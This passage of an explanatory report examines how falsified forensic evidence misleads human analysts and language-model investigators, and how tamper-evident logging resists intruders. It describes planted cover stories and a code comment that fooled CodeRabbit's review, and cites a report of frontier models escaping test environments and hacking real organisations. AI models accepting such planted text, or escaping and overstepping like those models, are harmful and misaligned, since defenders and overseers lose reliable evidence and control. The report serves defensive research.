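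Investigators can only partly copy this. A reviewer can judge code without its description, but a command line or a program's path is itself evidence of what happened. Deleting it could remove the only trace of the attack. Investigators can instead hide such fields for the model's first reading, record the result, and then show the model the fields as claims to check.

The check must also rely on something other than the intruder's text. CodeRabbit checked one change by searching the file for a function that makes user input safe to display. The attacker had written the function's name in a comment, so the search found a match and CodeRabbit accepted the vulnerable code. A model that searches the compromised server for confirmation of a cover story can make the same mistake.

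In the example case, the scheduled task includes a change ticket number. Finding the same number in the task's description or in a script on the server would not verify the ticket, because an intruder could have written it in both places. The model needs to look up the ticket in a system the intruder did not control and check whether it exists, who approved it, and whether it covers a 41 GB transfer at two in the morning.

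## Whether models are easier to mislead than human analysts

Researchers have apparently never given the same falsified forensic evidence to language models and human analysts, so nobody can say in general which are easier to mislead. The available evidence comes from separate studies of each and from direct comparisons on other material, such as hotel reviews and news comments. Early models classified more statements as true than people did, but some later models did not. In one trial, analysts who saw a model's wrong "not malicious" verdict missed far more attacks than analysts who worked alone.

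Four questions are easy to confuse here:

- *Believing a false claim:* does the reader accept a false record at face value?
- *Failing to look further:* does the reader stop before finding the record that would expose it?
- *Being swayed by context:* does a background story or a label change what the reader finds in the same evidence?
- *Repeating the same error:* does the same false evidence mislead one reader after another, as it might if all the readers are copies of one model?

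A model could do worse than people on one of these and better on another.

### How well people detect tampered evidence

In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) gave forensics students a copy of a Linux computer's disk and asked them to alter it so that an investigator would conclude that somebody had visited a certain website and downloaded pictures. Each student then judged one disk copy, which was either a forgery or an original on which the visit had really happened. The 11 students who finished both tasks caught all six forgeries and mistook one of five originals for a forgery. The student who made that mistake had found log entries showing that time synchronisation was off, which had nothing to do with tampering.

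Forging a disk took almost nine hours on average. In a talk transcribed in Forensic Focus' *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, Hösch reports that it took an average of 386 minutes to recognise an original and 680 to recognise a forgery. The slowest analysis was of a disk from which the forger had deleted log files. The tampering was fairly obvious, but the student struggled to prove it.

In *Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard*, Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020) repeated the experiment with copies of a computer's working memory. Students planted traces of a connection to a server in the copies. Forging took longer, about 15 hours on average, but two of the ten forgeries fooled the students who examined them. The researchers also used the copies in a contest at a forensics conference, where teams of professionals and academics had 105 minutes to judge up to 40 of them. The published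 results cover the five teams that took part throughout and were not guessing most of their answers.

In *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (2022), Schneider, Düsel and colleagues asked students to remove evidence of a website visit instead of adding it. The instructions were ambiguous, and the researchers had to change the background story partway through. They repeated the experiment with clearer instructions and then ran another conference contest.

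| Task | Readers | Originals recognised | Forgeries recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visit added to a disk | 11 students | 4 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Connection added to memory | 22 students | 12 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Connection added to memory | 5 contest teams | 84 of 92 | 75 of 91 |
| Website visit removed from a disk | 22 students | 12 of 12 | 20 of 31 |
| The same, with clearer instructions | 21 students | 18 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
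| Website visit removed from a disk | 14 contest teams | 30 of 47 | 34 of 54 |

The repeat experiment counts against the idea that people notice added evidence more easily than missing evidence, because students recognised 19 of 21 forgeries once the task was clear. In the second contest, the teams were right about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but some teams did guess. Schneider and colleagues regard the 2022 data as too noisy for statistical conclusions.

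They say the forgers failed because changing one timestamp or reference often makes it inconsistent with another, and correcting the second creates a further inconsistency. One leading contest team looked for such errors by trying to rebuild the computer and comparing its version with the evidence.

These detection rates probably overstate how well people do in real investigations. The participants knew that some images were forged, and Freiling and Hösch told their students that an image was as likely to be forged as not. Investigators normally have no such warning. Just knowing that deception is possible can change behaviour. *Rouxii* (2026) describes the Tularosa study, in which 130 professional penetration testers worked under different conditions. Those who were told that the network might contain decoys worked harder and made less progress, even when they could not reliably identify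 the decoys.

The even mix also makes an accusation of forgery look more reliable than it would be in practice. In the memory contest, teams flagged 82% of forgeries and 9% of originals, so about 90% of the images they flagged were forged. If only one image in a hundred were forged and the teams kept the same rates, only about 9% of the flagged images would be forged.

In other respects, the experiments were harder than real cases. The forgers could change anything on the image, and the readers had no router log or other outside record to compare it with. But the forgers were students, and a skilled intruder might make fewer mistakes.

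### Believing a false claim

Psychologists measure *truth bias*, the tendency to believe statements, as the share of statements that a reader judges to be true. If half the statements are true, a share above 50% indicates truth bias. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and early language models. People judged 59–64% of the statements to be true, and the models 67–99%. People told truth from lies with 50–53% accuracy, hardly better than chance.

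Newer models vary much more. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive, under three prompts. In the main comparison, models trained to reason step by step judged 59.3% of reviews to be true on average, and the other models 71.0%. OpenAI's o3, at 54.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 44.8%, fell below the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 judged 78.7% to be true, so models trained to reason are not always more sceptical. The study had no human judges, so the comparison with people is indirect.

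Some models detected more deception when warned about it. When the prompt mentioned that a review might be deceptive, o3 recognised 75% of the deceptive reviews, up from 59%, while its accuracy on truthful ones fell only from 75% to 74%. The warning barely affected GPT-4.1, which still judged 93% of the reviews to be true. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that asking small models to reason step by step made them call more texts deceptive, while larger models kept their bias towards judging texts true.

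Someone reading a hotel review has only the text and must judge the writer's honesty from its wording. The wording of a timestamp reveals nothing about whether it is genuine, but an investigator can check a file date against other records. Truth bias shows whether a reader tends to believe or doubt a claim that can't be checked, such as a cover story given to a model without access to the ticket system.

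Models also do better than people on some false claims. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) compared four models with earlier surveys of people. Under a neutral prompt, the models accepted 8–24% of the myths, while the two groups of people accepted 51% and 63%. This mostly tests knowledge, since training data includes many corrections of these myths. Training can't give a model the facts of a particular security incident, such as when someone created a file on a server.

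Fabricated evidence can look convincing to people too. Domain experts rated 89.5% of the invented evidence in *The Facade of Truth* as credible. The study tested whether the evidence changed the models' beliefs, but not whether it changed the experts' beliefs.

An intruder can also use a model to write the false evidence. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and Meta's Llama 3.3 to rewrite personal stories so that a lie detector, a small trained text classifier, would misclassify them. Each had up to ten attempts, with feedback after every one. Llama made 90.6% of the invented stories pass as true, compared with 52.7% for people. It made only 4.2% of the true stories look false, compared with 52.2% for people. The experiment does not show whether the rewritten stories would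 fool analysts or larger models, but it suggests that tests using only false evidence written by people could underestimate the risk to automated readers.

### Failing to look further

In ALERT-BENCH, the model often missed attacks when its searches retrieved too little. People also stop too early. In the memory experiment, the two students who accepted a forgery spent 150 minutes on average, one of them only an hour, while those who caught one averaged 375 minutes. The contest teams' median recorded time on the forgeries they missed was eight seconds, although the clock restarted whenever a team reopened an image.

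Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, gave 53 working examiners from eight countries the same unfalsified data from a work computer and asked them to investigate a leak of confidential information. The researchers counted how many of 11 chosen traces each examiner found. Some traces took more searching than others, but none was complex. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, no examiner found all 11, and two-thirds found between five and eight.

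These results show that both people and models can stop before reaching the decisive evidence, but not which do so more often. ALERT-BENCH counted searches through company logs, while people in the forensic experiments had hours to examine one disk or memory image. A fair comparison would put the same contradictory record in the same place for people and models and count how often each opened it.

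Searching longer can also lead an analyst to see tampering where there is none. The student who wrongly rejected an original disk had spent more time on it than most of the others spent on theirs. Hösch remarked that anyone who searches long enough will find something hard to explain. A model that can run hundreds of searches will find many oddities, so a test should also count how often it mistakes them for tampering.

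### Being swayed by context

Sunde and Dror also varied what the examiners knew about the suspect. One group read that the suspect had confessed, another that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, and a third read information suggesting innocence. A control group received only the basic scenario. The examiners who read about the wage dispute found the most traces, and those who read information suggesting innocence found the fewest. Those who read about the confession found about as many traces as the control group.

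Agreement was low even among examiners given the same background story. The best score was 0.51, and anything below 0.667 is considered inadequate on that measure. A single examiner's findings are therefore a poor standard for judging a model. The evidence was genuine, so the study shows only that context affects what examiners find. An intruder can supply context too, for example by leaving a maintenance note that makes later activity look expected.

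The closest to a direct comparison is an experiment in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026). It gave 505 people and three models the same news comments, some of which contained logical fallacies, with either no label or a label stating that a person, an AI or both had written them. Both groups rated the logic from 1 to 5. People gave the faulty comments an average of 2.40 without a label, but 3.35 when they were labelled as human-written. The labels did not significantly affect how GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished faulty comments from sound ones.

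This is good evidence that people can be easier to sway than models. But the participants were members of the public and could find each fallacy in the comment itself. A label about authorship also differs from a claim about what happened on a server.

Models do react to labels that bear on the task. Liu and Gao describe an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, who added information such as the author's identity or an earlier automated verdict to real program functions. All eight models tested were susceptible to it. The context of a question can also reverse a model's tendency to judge statements true, so its bias in one setting is a poor guide to its bias in another. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* summarises 12 studies with an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model judged 71.7% of statements about friends to be true. MSUToday (2025), a university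 news site, reports that in interrogations about cheating it correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

### Repeating the same error

Many organisations may use the same model, so a trick that works on one copy may work on the others. Suppose an intruder plants the same forged record at ten companies, and each company's analyst, human or model, has a 20% chance of accepting it. On average, two of the ten will accept it. If the analysts err independently, the chance that all ten accept it is about one in ten million. If they are copies of one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 20%. For the same reason, adding an independent second analyst at one company would cut the chance that every check accepts the record from 20% to 4%, while running such a model a second time would leave it at 20%.

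Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In the triage tests described earlier, the same model did not always give the same answer, and cover stories worked less well on models they were not written for. Companies also give their models different tools and background information. These results make shared errors plausible, but nobody has measured how strongly errors coincide across real investigations.

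There is a little evidence that different people miss different forgeries. In the memory contest, the five teams' 16 missed forgeries involved 14 different images. Each forgery had gone to between four and five teams on average, so if the same few had fooled everyone, the misses would have involved only about four images. Guessing could also scatter mistakes in this way. People do share some weaknesses, since one of the 14 images had already fooled a student in the earlier experiment.

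### When analysts receive a wrong answer from a model

In most investigations, a person and a model will share the decision. *Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can lead people to accept wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias to limited attention, and found that people were especially likely to skip checks when they were busy, which security teams usually are.

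Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested this with 167 security analysts and a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, 2025). Each analyst judged 25 real emails that employees had reported. The 52 analysts in the control group worked without the product, while 56 others saw its verdict and explanation for every email. A third group saw the emails in the product's order of priority but did not know the product was involved.

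The product had classified every email in the sample correctly, so Bono created mistakes by swapping in wrong verdicts with matching explanations. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

When the product wrongly called an attack "not malicious", analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. When it wrongly called a harmless email "malicious", they erred 54% of the time, compared with 48% in the control group, a difference that could have been chance. Analysts seemed to follow false reassurance much more than false alarms, the same asymmetry that Liu and Gao found in models. Emails that the product called malicious came first in the queue, while the control group saw emails in random order,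 which may explain part of the gap.

The product also helped. Analysts who saw its verdicts correctly judged 86% of the harmless emails that it had classified correctly, compared with 65% for the control group. Bono concludes that reviewing emails the product classifies as harmless is a poor use of time, because analysts usually agree with it. That may be sensible for ordinary mail, but it is risky when an intruder is trying to deceive the model. Even analysts who had seen the wrong verdict caught 54% of those attacks, and they would catch none if the product closed such emails automatically.

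Phishing triage is similar to alert triage, and the analysts were professionals with a financial incentive to be accurate. But Bono supplied generic false explanations, while an intruder might plant a specific one. The analysts also spent about a minute on each email, so the result may not apply to an investigation that lasts several days.

Two studies of lie detection together leave it unclear how people respond to a machine's accusations. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people trusted a lie-detection system less the more certain it was that somebody was lying. *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* (Neuroscience News) describes a study in which people made more accusations when the system accused someone first, though only a third chose to use it. Neither study involved security analysts.

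Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of people who work in security operations, ranked over-reliance on models above invented answers as a concern. Analysts could record their own verdict before they see the model's, a practice that reduced over-reliance in research that Liu and Gao cite. Explanations are a less dependable safeguard because they can increase over-reliance, and they help mainly when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem.

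### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test would give analysts and models the same cases, records, search tools and background information. The example case could be one of these cases, in two versions. In the first, the scheduled task would be a real backup with an approved ticket. In the second, an intruder would have invented the backup and the ticket, and the ticket system would show no approval. Each analyst or model would see only one version. The test would compare analysts working alone, models, and analysts who first see a model's answer.

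| Question | What the researchers vary | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Believing a false claim | Whether the ticket is genuine | How often readers accept the false ticket and reject the genuine one |
| Failing to look further | Whether the contradictory record is in the alert or in another system | How often readers open that record |
| Being swayed by context | The background story, with the evidence unchanged | How often the finding changes |
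| Repeating the same error | The reader, with several analysts and repeated runs of several models on each case | How often readers fail on the same cases |

Half the readers in each group should be warned that evidence may be false, and half should not. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the detection rate in the tampering experiments came from participants knowing that forgeries were present. The cases should also include authentic evidence that looks odd, so that a reader who calls everything suspicious does not score well.

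The participants need to vary in skill. Forensic Resources' *Results from a Black Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* reports that examiners' accuracy varied widely and that completing a certification programme was the only factor associated with better scores. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model, while varying the reasoning and confidence the model shows them. Adding falsified evidence to that design would cover much of what is missing.

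Schneider and colleagues' failed repetitions suggest that researchers should test the instructions in a small pilot, choose convincing forgeries beforehand, have at least two people examine each one, and avoid contests, where time pressure encourages guessing.

The experiment would need to be much larger than the earlier ones with students. Distinguishing a 20% miss rate from a 40% one, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 80 independent judgements of falsified cases in each group. In the first round of Freiling and Hösch's experiment, the students judged six falsified cases.

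## Keeping records that an intruder cannot quietly change

An organisation has to protect its logs before a break-in, because an intruder who controls a machine can usually edit or delete the records stored on it. The organisation can keep a *tamper-evident log*, which lets a program detect later changes to the records. It can also use *out-of-band collection*, which records events through a system that the investigated machine and its administrators cannot alter.

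### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. For each new record, the logging program computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

where H is a hash function and h(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous record. The first record uses an agreed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every record before it. To check the log, a program repeats the calculation from the beginning and compares its results with the stored hashes.

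Suppose a log has 1,000 records and an intruder changes record 400. The recalculated h(400) no longer matches the stored hash. Deleting a record from the middle, inserting one or swapping two also causes a mismatch. But the calculation uses no secret, so an intruder who controls the log can recalculate every hash from h(400) to h(1000) and store the new values, and the forged log then passes the check.

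A *checkpoint*, a copy of a recent hash on a machine the intruder does not control, prevents this. If another machine holds h(900), nobody can change the first 900 records without producing a different h(900). The intruder can still rewrite records 901 to 1,000 or delete them. Deleting records from the end of a log is called *truncation*, and a hash chain alone cannot reveal it because the shorter chain is still valid. If nobody holds a checkpoint, the intruder can replace the whole log with an invented one.

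Suppose the server in the example case had sent its latest hash to another machine every hour. Investigators could use the 01:00 hash to detect any later change to the record of the 00:52 login. The later hashes would help explain the gap from 01:10 to 03:10. If the server kept logging and the intruder deleted the records afterwards, the 02:00 hash would cover records that are no longer in the log. If the intruder stopped the logger at 01:10, the hash would have stopped changing or stopped arriving, although a fault could have the same effect. The hashes would not bring back the missing records in either case.

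### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a stronger design for machines that contact a trusted computer only occasionally. They developed it further in a 1999 journal article, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. It adds a secret key that changes with every record:

1. Before logging starts, the machine and the trusted computer agree on a secret key, A(0).
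2. For record *j*, the machine extends the hash chain and uses the key A(j) to compute a *message authentication code* from the new hash. Only someone who has the key can produce the right code.
3. The machine derives the next key, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and permanently erases A(j).

The trusted computer knows A(0), so it can calculate every later key and check every code. An intruder who takes over after record 1,000 finds only A(1001). Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or forge the earlier codes. Cryptographers call this property *forward security*. It does not protect a record if the intruder takes over before the machine has erased that record's key.

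Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record with a key derived from A(j). An intruder then cannot read the log's existing records of the break-in, which makes it harder to invent a cover story that fits them. Most ordinary logs lack this protection.

The changing keys also make truncation harder to hide. An intruder could delete the last 50 of 1,000 records, but adding a new record 951 would require A(951), which the machine has erased, so the log would have to end at record 950. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the trusted computer acknowledges the start of each log, and the machine writes a closing record at the end. A missing log or closing record therefore needs an explanation, but a missing closing record doesn't prove tampering, because a crash can also prevent the machine from writing one.

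Two machines can strengthen each other's logs by exchanging their latest hashes. An intruder who rewrites one log must then also rewrite the other to avoid a contradiction.

According to Schneier and Kelsey, no method can make the records a machine writes after a takeover trustworthy, because the intruder controls what it writes. Cryptography can reveal that somebody deleted a record, but preventing the deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a research laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

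### Merkle trees

Checking whether one record belongs to a hash chain can require processing millions of others. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a much faster method that uses a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs.

In a log of four records, the log server hashes each record to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then computes *p* = H(a, b), *q* = H(c, d) and the root, H(p, q). To prove that record 3 is in the log, the server supplies the record, *d* and *p*. The checker hashes the record to get *c*, hashes *c* with *d* to get *q*, and hashes *p* with *q* to get a root. If this matches the root the checker already holds, the record is in the log.

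That proof needed two hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a proof for one of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In Crosby and Wallach's tests on a log of 80 million events, a proof took 3 KB. They estimated that a hash chain might need 800 MB.

A proof of this kind shows only that a record is in the log behind one root. The server could roll the log back to an earlier state and continue it differently, or keep two versions and show them to different people. Crosby and Wallach therefore added a second kind of proof, which shows that the log behind a newer root begins with the same records as the log behind an older one. This proof contains enough of the tree for a checker to recalculate both roots.

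Somebody must request these proofs, because if nobody checks a record, the server can change it without being caught. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each machine that submits a record immediately passes the new root to independent auditors, who compare the roots they have received. The design also lets an organisation delete old records under an agreed policy and prove that it deleted nothing else, which helps investigators distinguish ordinary clean-up from tampering.

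A Merkle tree makes checking faster, but it has the same blind spots as a hash chain:

| What the intruder does | Chain or tree, no checkpoint elsewhere | Chain or tree, checkpoint elsewhere | Forward-secure keys, first key held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a record or deletes one from the middle | Missed if the intruder recalculates the hashes | Detected if the checkpoint covers the record | Detected if the record predates the takeover |
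| Cuts off the end | Missed | Detected if the checkpoint covers the missing records | Detected if later records or a closing record should exist |
| Replaces the whole log | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Writes false records after taking over | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Records that never reach the log

These methods protect a record only after it enters the log, and an intruder may tamper with it before then. On Linux, detailed logs contain *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file, start another program or use the network. The kernel puts a record of each call in a memory buffer, and a logging program later writes it to disk or sends it elsewhere.

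Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, showed that an intruder who gains administrator rights can remove records from the buffer before the logging program stores them. This is a *race condition* attack, because the result depends on whether the intruder or the logger acts first. The removed records never enter the hash chain, so the chain still passes its check. These records may include the only trace of how the intruder gained control.

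Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, measured how long records remain open to tampering, which they call the *tamper window*. They chose the three flaws with the fastest working attacks from 15 recent flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator. The attacks took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds to gain control and shut down the logger. Under heavy load, two widely available loggers, auditd and Sysdig, left records exposed for between 1 and 10 seconds. A faster logger, eAudit, typically left them exposed for 75 milliseconds under heavy load but for several seconds on an idle machine. Each processor core emptied only its own store of records, so records could remain in an idle core's store.

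One solution is to add an authentication code to each record as soon as the event occurs. Paccagnella and colleagues built a system called KennyLoggings that does this inside the kernel. An intruder can still remove a record from the buffer, but a check will show that it is missing. *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports that KennyLoggings slowed demanding applications by 8–11%.

Mishra and Sekar found that KennyLoggings and a later system, QuickLog2, slowed programs much more under heavier loads. Programs took 6 to 10 times as long on one core and up to 21 to 31 times as long on eight. At the lighter loads of the original studies, they also measured slowdowns of around 10%. One of those earlier tests had produced only 4,000 events a second, while Mishra and Sekar's workloads averaged about 250,000 on one core and 1.27 million on eight. A team should therefore test a secure logger at its own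 busiest load before relying on a published figure.

Other designs use special hardware to move records out of the intruder's reach:

- HardLog sends records to a separate device that only allows additions. It stores the most critical events before the program can continue, and the rest within 15 milliseconds.
- OmniLog interrupts each system call and copies the record into a protected area of memory.
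- HitchHiker, presented in *The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024), avoids that copying. It withdraws the operating system's access to the memory holding the records by a fixed deadline.

Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, runs on standard Linux. Active cores also empty the stores of idle cores, and the machine immediately sends the records to a remote server that accepts additions but no changes. In at least 90% of measurements, records left the machine within 5 milliseconds, which is faster than the quickest attack they tested. The average overhead was 9.5%, compared with 8.4% for eAudit. Adding an authentication code to every record raised the overhead to 15%.

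WinSeal's codes are useful when the network fails. Even a delay of less than a second lets records pile up on the machine. An intruder can delete them there, but the codes will reveal the deletion. WinSeal also gives every record a sequence number and derives the record's key from that number. If the logger loses one record under heavy load, a program can still verify the records after it, which some earlier designs did not allow.

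According to Mishra and Sekar, a similar system called Nitro has an overhead of only 6% but leaves records exposed about a thousand times longer than WinSeal does. Nitro relies on intruders choosing not to delete records, since deletion would reveal their presence. The designers of Custos, another tamper-evident system, similarly argue that an intruder must either leave the evidence in place or delete it and be detected. But an intruder who expects to be discovered anyway, for example after leaving a ransom note, may still prefer to delete the evidence.

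### Collecting records somewhere else

Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection can send each new record to a trusted computer immediately. Their more complicated design is for machines that lack such a connection. The less often a machine reports, the more records an intruder can destroy before the next report.

Forwarding records to a log server helps only if the intruder cannot also control that server. The server needs separate administrator accounts from the rest of the network. Otherwise, one stolen password may let an intruder erase both copies. The machines that send records should be able to add new ones but not change or remove old ones. *Write-once storage* prevents even an administrator from deleting a record before a set date.

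The log server can also raise an alert when a machine stops sending records. If the server in the example case normally sent a record every few seconds, the team could have learned of the gap soon after 01:10, about 45 minutes before the large transfer began, rather than in the morning.

Other useful records come from systems that run outside the compromised machine:

- *Network flow records* summarise connections that pass through a router or firewall, including the addresses, times and number of bytes, but not the content.
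- *Hypervisor logs* come from the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. They can show when somebody started a virtual machine, paused it or copied its disk.
- *Cloud control-plane logs* record requests to the cloud provider, such as creating a machine or changing someone's permissions. They do not show what programs do inside the machine.

An intruder inside a virtual machine normally cannot alter any of these. Someone who has stolen a cloud administrator's password may be able to switch off the control-plane log, although that request usually leaves its own record.

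These methods compare as follows, with the measured figures taken from Mishra and Sekar:

| Method | Cost | Delay before the record is protected | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with hourly checkpoints | Very little computing or network traffic | Up to an hour | An intruder can rewrite records newer than the last checkpoint |
| Authentication code for every record | 5.5 percentage points in WinSeal, much more in some older designs | Almost none | An intruder can delete records, but not secretly |
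| Immediate forwarding | 9.5% overhead in WinSeal, plus a log server | Usually under 5 ms in WinSeal, seconds with common loggers under load | Records waiting to leave, and false ones sent after a takeover |
| Dedicated audit device (HardLog) | Special hardware and a modified kernel | None for critical events, up to 15 ms for others | Less critical events in the last 15 ms |
| Write-once storage | Space that nobody can free early | Until the record reaches the storage | Anything falsified before it arrives |
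| Network flow records | A collector, but no load on the server | Often minutes | Content, and traffic that takes another route |
| Hypervisor logs | Storage and a separately managed hypervisor | Usually seconds or minutes | Most activity inside the virtual machine |
| Cloud control-plane logs | Storage and possibly provider fees | Usually minutes | Activity inside machines, and misuse of stolen cloud accounts |

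A practical arrangement for an important server would combine immediate forwarding, write-once storage and flow records from the network. A laptop that is often offline needs authentication codes more, because its records may stay on the machine for hours.

These protections can also help a language model interpret an empty search, which the model in ALERT-BENCH often treated as a reason to dismiss an alert. A search tool could use sequence numbers to return "no matches, but 900 records from this period are missing" instead of an empty list, which would give the model a reason to keep the alert open. An ordinary program should do the checking, since it can calculate hashes exactly, and pass only the result to the model.

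### Official guidance

Government agencies have urged organisations to improve their logs partly because of *living off the land*, in which intruders attack with tools already on the system, so their activity looks like ordinary administration. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases event logging best practices* quotes the cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) making this argument for earlier joint guidance, which covers company networks, cloud services, mobile devices and industrial systems.

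In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a Logging Reference Architecture for federal agencies. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, it covers logs from collection and transport to storage, protection and validation. In *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, published by Help Net Security, Zorz (2026) writes that the architecture's central question is whether defenders can use their logs when an attack happens. The article adds that the checklists also cover whether the protections work and whether the team can detect that logging has degraded. A private company can use the same questions. For the server in the example case, it could test the last one by switching off the logger and timing how long the team takes to notice.

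More recent guidance deals with AI agents that exceed their instructions. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the document followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

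Three of the practices apply directly to logs: organisations should monitor for unexpected activity, validate and secure the monitors, and collect, retain and analyse evidence. Another practice is to route any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, and to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the controls. Such a gateway can provide out-of-band collection because it records the agent's traffic outside the machine the agent runs on. Johnson adds that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the agents.

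These practices are not about intruders who plant false evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions caused by an attacker's prompt injection from their definition of an AI control incident, because they count those actions as instructed. But they say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, which could include a security team with an autonomous investigator.

For that team, the most useful rule is that the investigating agent should not be able to change the logs it reads. In May, CISA (2026) and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued wider guidance on adopting AI agents. The guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and recording their tool calls and decisions, according to a commentary on it, *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*. A protected record of the agent's searches also lets a reviewer see which evidence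 the agent examined before reaching a verdict.

### Accurate records of false statements

A tamper-evident log can show that a record has not changed since the system stored it, but not that the record was true to begin with. Suppose the server in the example case had kept logging throughout the night, and the intruder had created the scheduled task with a description calling it an approved backup. The server would have recorded the false description exactly, added it to the hash chain and sent a copy to write-once storage, and every later check would have succeeded.

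Crosby and Wallach accept this limit and note that a malicious machine can submit garbage to a log that works perfectly. Heinzl and Nissl make the same point about the kernel, which accurately records an intruder's ordinary system calls. They also separate two questions that investigators can easily confuse: whether a conclusion follows from the records, and whether the records match what happened. Formally proving that the conclusion follows does not establish that the records are true.

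The protected record supports a narrower finding, that a particular account created a task with this description at this time. It also prevents the intruder from altering the description later. If the team finds that the change ticket it cites does not exist, the intruder cannot substitute the number of a real one.

The result of a successful check therefore needs careful wording if a model will read it. A label such as "verified" next to the task could make the task's false description look approved. The false assurances in the code-review studies suggest this risk is real, although those studies did not test integrity labels. A safer label would be "unchanged since storage; description written by the account that created the task".

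### What the router's record establishes

The router's record of 41 GB is stronger evidence than anything stored on the compromised server, but only if the intruder could not also reach the router. Investigators should check whether the same administrator account managed both machines and whether the server held a password for the router. If a separate collector has a copy of the record, they should use that copy instead of reading the total from the router.

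When the record left the router also matters. Suppose the router sent its running totals every five minutes to write-once storage with separate credentials. An intruder who took over the router at 02:30 could falsify later totals, but not those the router had sent by 02:25. If the totals had stayed in the router's memory until morning, the intruder could have changed all of them.

Next, the team should check what the number measures. Sending 41 GB in 55 minutes requires a connection that can average about 99 megabits a second. Some routers examine only a sample of the traffic, in which case the total is an estimate. The record also identifies a network address, not a person or program, and investigators need other records to show that the address belonged to the server at the time.

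Even an exact total of the bytes sent does not show how much of the company's data left. The intruder could have compressed the files, making the transfer smaller than the original data, or added meaningless data to make it larger. A genuine backup to an outside provider could also produce the same flow record as a theft.

If these checks succeed, the investigators can state that about 41 GB left the network between 01:55 and 02:50. A model might instead write that "the router confirms a 41 GB backup". The intruder could not change the 41 GB figure but may have invented the purpose of the transfer, so the investigators should remove the word "backup" until they have separate evidence for it.

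## Checking file timestamps and the order of events

In the example case, Windows lists the program's creation time as 09:00:00 on 14 March 2021, with no fraction of a second. Two other records on the same server show that it was created at 01:42:17 on 3 June 2026. Investigators who accept the 2021 date will treat the program as an old file unrelated to the break-in. Comparing the records reveals the contradiction, but moving files and installing software can produce similar contradictions.

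### How a tool builds a timeline

Plaso is a widely used open-source tool for building timelines. It has a separate parser for each kind of artifact, such as browser histories, event logs and the file system's index. Each parser creates an entry for each timestamp it finds, recording the time, what it refers to and where it came from. Plaso then converts the times to a common time zone and merges the entries into one list sorted by time. A file can appear in this list several times because, as *Exploratory Analysis of File System Metadata for Rapid Investigation of Security Incidents* (2020) explains, each file has several timestamps that may differ.

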